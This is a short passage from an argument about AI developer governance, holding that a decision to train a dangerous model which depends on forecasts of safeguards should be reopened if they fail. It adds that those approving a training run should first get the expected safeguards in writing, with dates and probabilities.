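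The duty to reopen decisions is the hardest to defend against this objection, because reopening one can lose a company months of work. A developer might avoid this duty by never admitting that a decision depended on a forecast, but it would then have to justify starting to train a dangerous model without saying that any safeguard will be ready. It should start only if it can do that, in which case the decision didn't need the forecast. The people who approve a training run should therefore first ask for the expected safeguards in writing, with dates and probabilities.
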